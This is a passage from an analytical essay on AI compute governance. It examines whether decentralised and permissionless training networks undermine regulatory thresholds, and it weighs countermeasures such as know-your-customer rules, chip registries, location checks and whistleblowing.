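Reinforcement learning falls between training and serving. The model attempts many problems, and a program scores the attempts and adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Most of the work is generating the attempts, which scattered machines can do separately. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to refine an existing model with 32 billion weights, and those generating attempts used four times as much compute as those doing the training. Kryś and colleagues expect this kind of post-training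 to suit decentralised networks particularly well, though they cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 did worse than the model it started from. If the method improves, the networks may contribute to restricted work mainly by modifying strong models that others have trained, which takes far less compute than building one.

### Dividing a run among several providers

A developer might also try to avoid a threshold by dividing one large run among several accounts or companies. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a bank transaction to avoid reporting rules. Kryś and colleagues think low-communication training makes it significantly more feasible, but are unsure how likely anyone is to attempt it.

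In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) argue that regulators could probably detect runs split up to avoid notice at large cloud companies. They assume that fewer than ten companies have enough hardware for a frontier run. Each company would verify its customers' identities, record the hardware and network traffic of each job, and report large jobs to a central body, which could then connect the parts. The aim is to slow violators down, because stopping them completely isn't feasible. If avoiding detection stretched a run to three years or more, they would call the result "effectively safe", because frontier models would have advanced by then.

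On a permissionless network, the hardware belongs to many owners, nobody has to verify the customers and no central body receives reports. Seferis and Fist also based their view of decentralised training on experiments with models of up to a billion weights on four servers, and Covenant-72B is 72 times the size of the largest of those models. Their argument still holds for frontier models, which only a few companies can train, but not for smaller restricted runs on anonymous machines.

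### Whether anyone could stop a run

Kryś and colleagues warn that decentralised training could leave governments unable to detect or shut down a large run. A true peer-to-peer network would have no operator for a government to contact, and it could replace any machine that dropped out.

The networks already cope well with losing machines. Agora kept up its speed while machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Covenant-72B had 24.4 active peers on average and used updates from 16.9 of them, so a spare could quickly replace one that left. Removing a few contributors wouldn't have stopped either run.

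Both runs still depended on identifiable companies. Pluralis admitted every machine to Agora and could have stopped doing so. Covenant-72B's peers exchanged their updates through Cloudflare's storage service, so Cloudflare could have interrupted the run, at least until the peers moved to another service.

It is less clear whether anyone could cut off the rewards. When Covenant AI left Bittensor in April, it alleged that co-founder Jacob Steeves had suspended payments to its part of the network. Steeves replied that he had no power to do this, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). If Covenant AI is right, a government that wanted to stop a run could pressure Steeves alone; otherwise it would have to persuade many more people.

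#### Controlling computing in general

Milton Mueller, a professor at Georgia Tech who studies internet governance, objects to governing AI as a separate technology. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he argues that "AI" is a label for a global system of devices, networks, data and software, and has no clear boundary with the rest of computing, so rules for AI become attempts to control computing as a whole. He concludes that many proposals are unworkable, would centralise power to an extraordinary degree, or both.

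This is a strong objection to monitoring consumer graphics cards, which millions of people use for games, but a weaker one to monitoring data-centre chips, which are expensive and have few uses at home. Kryś and colleagues argue that low-communication training changes how developers can use chips but doesn't reduce how many they need, so export controls should remain relevant. The largest companies can adopt the same training methods and will still have far more hardware.

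*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) also treats chips as a practical place to apply controls, partly because fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced ones in 2023. But the strongest measures, such as meters inside the chip that count operations, aren't ready. One estimate is that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and deploying them widely another four. If work had started when the paper appeared in April 2026, such meters would become common between late 2031 and 2034. Decentralised training could have caught up with the frontier by then if the trend Epoch AI describes continues.

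*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that regulators need to design their rules to detect and prevent illicit distributed training. Its proposed countermeasures are whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and registration thresholds for a cluster's memory and computing power. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains how some of these would work under a treaty. Governments would first locate most existing AI chips, reward and protect people who report secret operations, and inspect sites at random or on suspicion. Owners would have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, which would include a Covenant-72B peer with eight B200s.

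Whistleblowing may work better on permissionless networks than their anonymity suggests. A joint run open to anyone has to advertise for contributors, and an overseer's staff could join under a pseudonym. In a run like Covenant-72B, they would receive a full copy of the model. This wouldn't help if a customer rented machines separately and didn't tell the owners what the machines were for.

### Where identity can re-enter

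To connect a key with a person, an overseer needs information from someone who deals with that person or their hardware. Possible sources include the businesses around a network and the chips.

**Market operators** can link a key to its jobs and earnings, and they can refuse service. On networks that sell answers, they also know which model the customer ordered. Ansari's September paper treats compute marketplaces as possible intermediaries for regulating inference, but notes that the EU AI Act puts its duties on developers and leaves responsibility for harm at the deployment stage largely unresolved. Making operators responsible would turn them into gatekeepers who have to keep records of everyone's jobs to protect themselves. It isn't obvious who would have the duty on a network without a central operator.

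**Payment records** show who funded an account and how much they spent, but not what the machine computed. Anti-money-laundering laws already require banks and card companies to identify their customers. A customer who pays in a network's own coin may have bought it through an exchange with similar duties. If the customer instead earned the coin by renting out a machine, there may be no such record. Searching payments for suspicious spending would also expose the purchases of many innocent people.

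**Hosting companies** keep billing records of which customer is responsible for each server and how much electricity and bandwidth it uses. Ansari therefore rates this information as usable now, although each company sees only its own premises. Few people are likely to keep eight B200s at home, so these records could cover many of the machines that matter most for large training runs. An overseer could identify which company to ask from an ownership endorsement, where a network requires one. US Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025, required reports on very large clusters. That requirement would not have covered Covenant-72B, because it applied only to clusters that could perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second and had connections faster than 100 gigabits a second. Using existing records is less intrusive than collecting new ones, but customers would still lose some of the privacy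 that led them to choose a pseudonymous market.

#### Customer identification

Know-your-customer rules would require whoever rents out large amounts of compute to check who the customer is, who owns the customer's company and what the compute is for. Under one proposal, providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold, without looking at code or data. Together, these measures would give an overseer the customer's name and total compute use, but the stated purpose could be false.

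The revoked US order also required cloud companies to verify foreign customers. Ansari considers such checks straightforward for a single company but rates them "near-term" overall, because a customer one company turns away can go to another. Extending the rules to permissionless networks would be much harder. If every owner had to check customers, someone renting out a gaming card would have to collect strangers' identity documents. That would create a privacy risk and probably drive small owners away. If only the market operator had to check them, the network would no longer be open to customers without approval.

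Inference creates a further problem because it may involve millions of small requests, many from other programs. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries intrudes on privacy more than monitoring training runs does, because it reveals what people ask.

#### Registering and locating chips

A chip registry, like the directory Shavit proposed, would identify a chip's owner, but not a customer who rents it or the job it runs. Ansari rates registries as near-term too. Export controls are already in force, and officials can use customs data to track shipments, but neither reliably shows who has a chip after a resale. A registry would add paperwork to every resale.

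Location checks would time a chip's signed replies to servers at known places, much as Alpay and Alpay timed rented machines. Ansari cites an estimate that a system with several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The checks would show that a chip was in a permitted country, which is useful for export controls, but a chip there could still run a restricted workload. Ansari rates the software version as near-term, while a version that resists tampering still needs research. For someone with a card at home, regular checks would reveal roughly where they live. Some proposals would also disable a chip that can't prove its location. Ansari expects many governments to reject this because it would give whoever controls the system power over other countries' hardware.

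Registration and location checks would also give governments evidence they don't currently have. In April 2026, Ansari found that the EU, the UK, and the US under the revoked order had all relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical way to verify them.

### What open networks are for

Supporters of open networks would say that many of these measures damage what they are trying to build. Kryś and colleagues describe several benefits these supporters claim. Collectively owned models could prevent a few companies or countries from controlling access to AI. People might also contribute private data, such as conversations or records from their cars, if they could keep it in their possession during training. The resulting models might reflect local conditions better, and countries could work together on a model while keeping their data at home.

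Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralised AI is good or bad. They suggest judging it by the risk it adds beyond what already exists, and think governments may not need to intervene if it stays well behind the frontier and society's defences improve. This is reasonable for pre-training from scratch, where decentralised AI is still far behind. It is less reassuring for serving and fine-tuning, because the networks can use the strongest model whose weights anyone has published or leaked.

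Some of these benefits don't require anonymity. Marin publishes its code, experiments and training logs and uses hardware from a known source, so outsiders can follow the run and know who is behind it. But that hardware came from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jen-Hsun Huang, and his wife Lori, and supporters of decentralised AI want to avoid this sort of dependence on a few powerful people.
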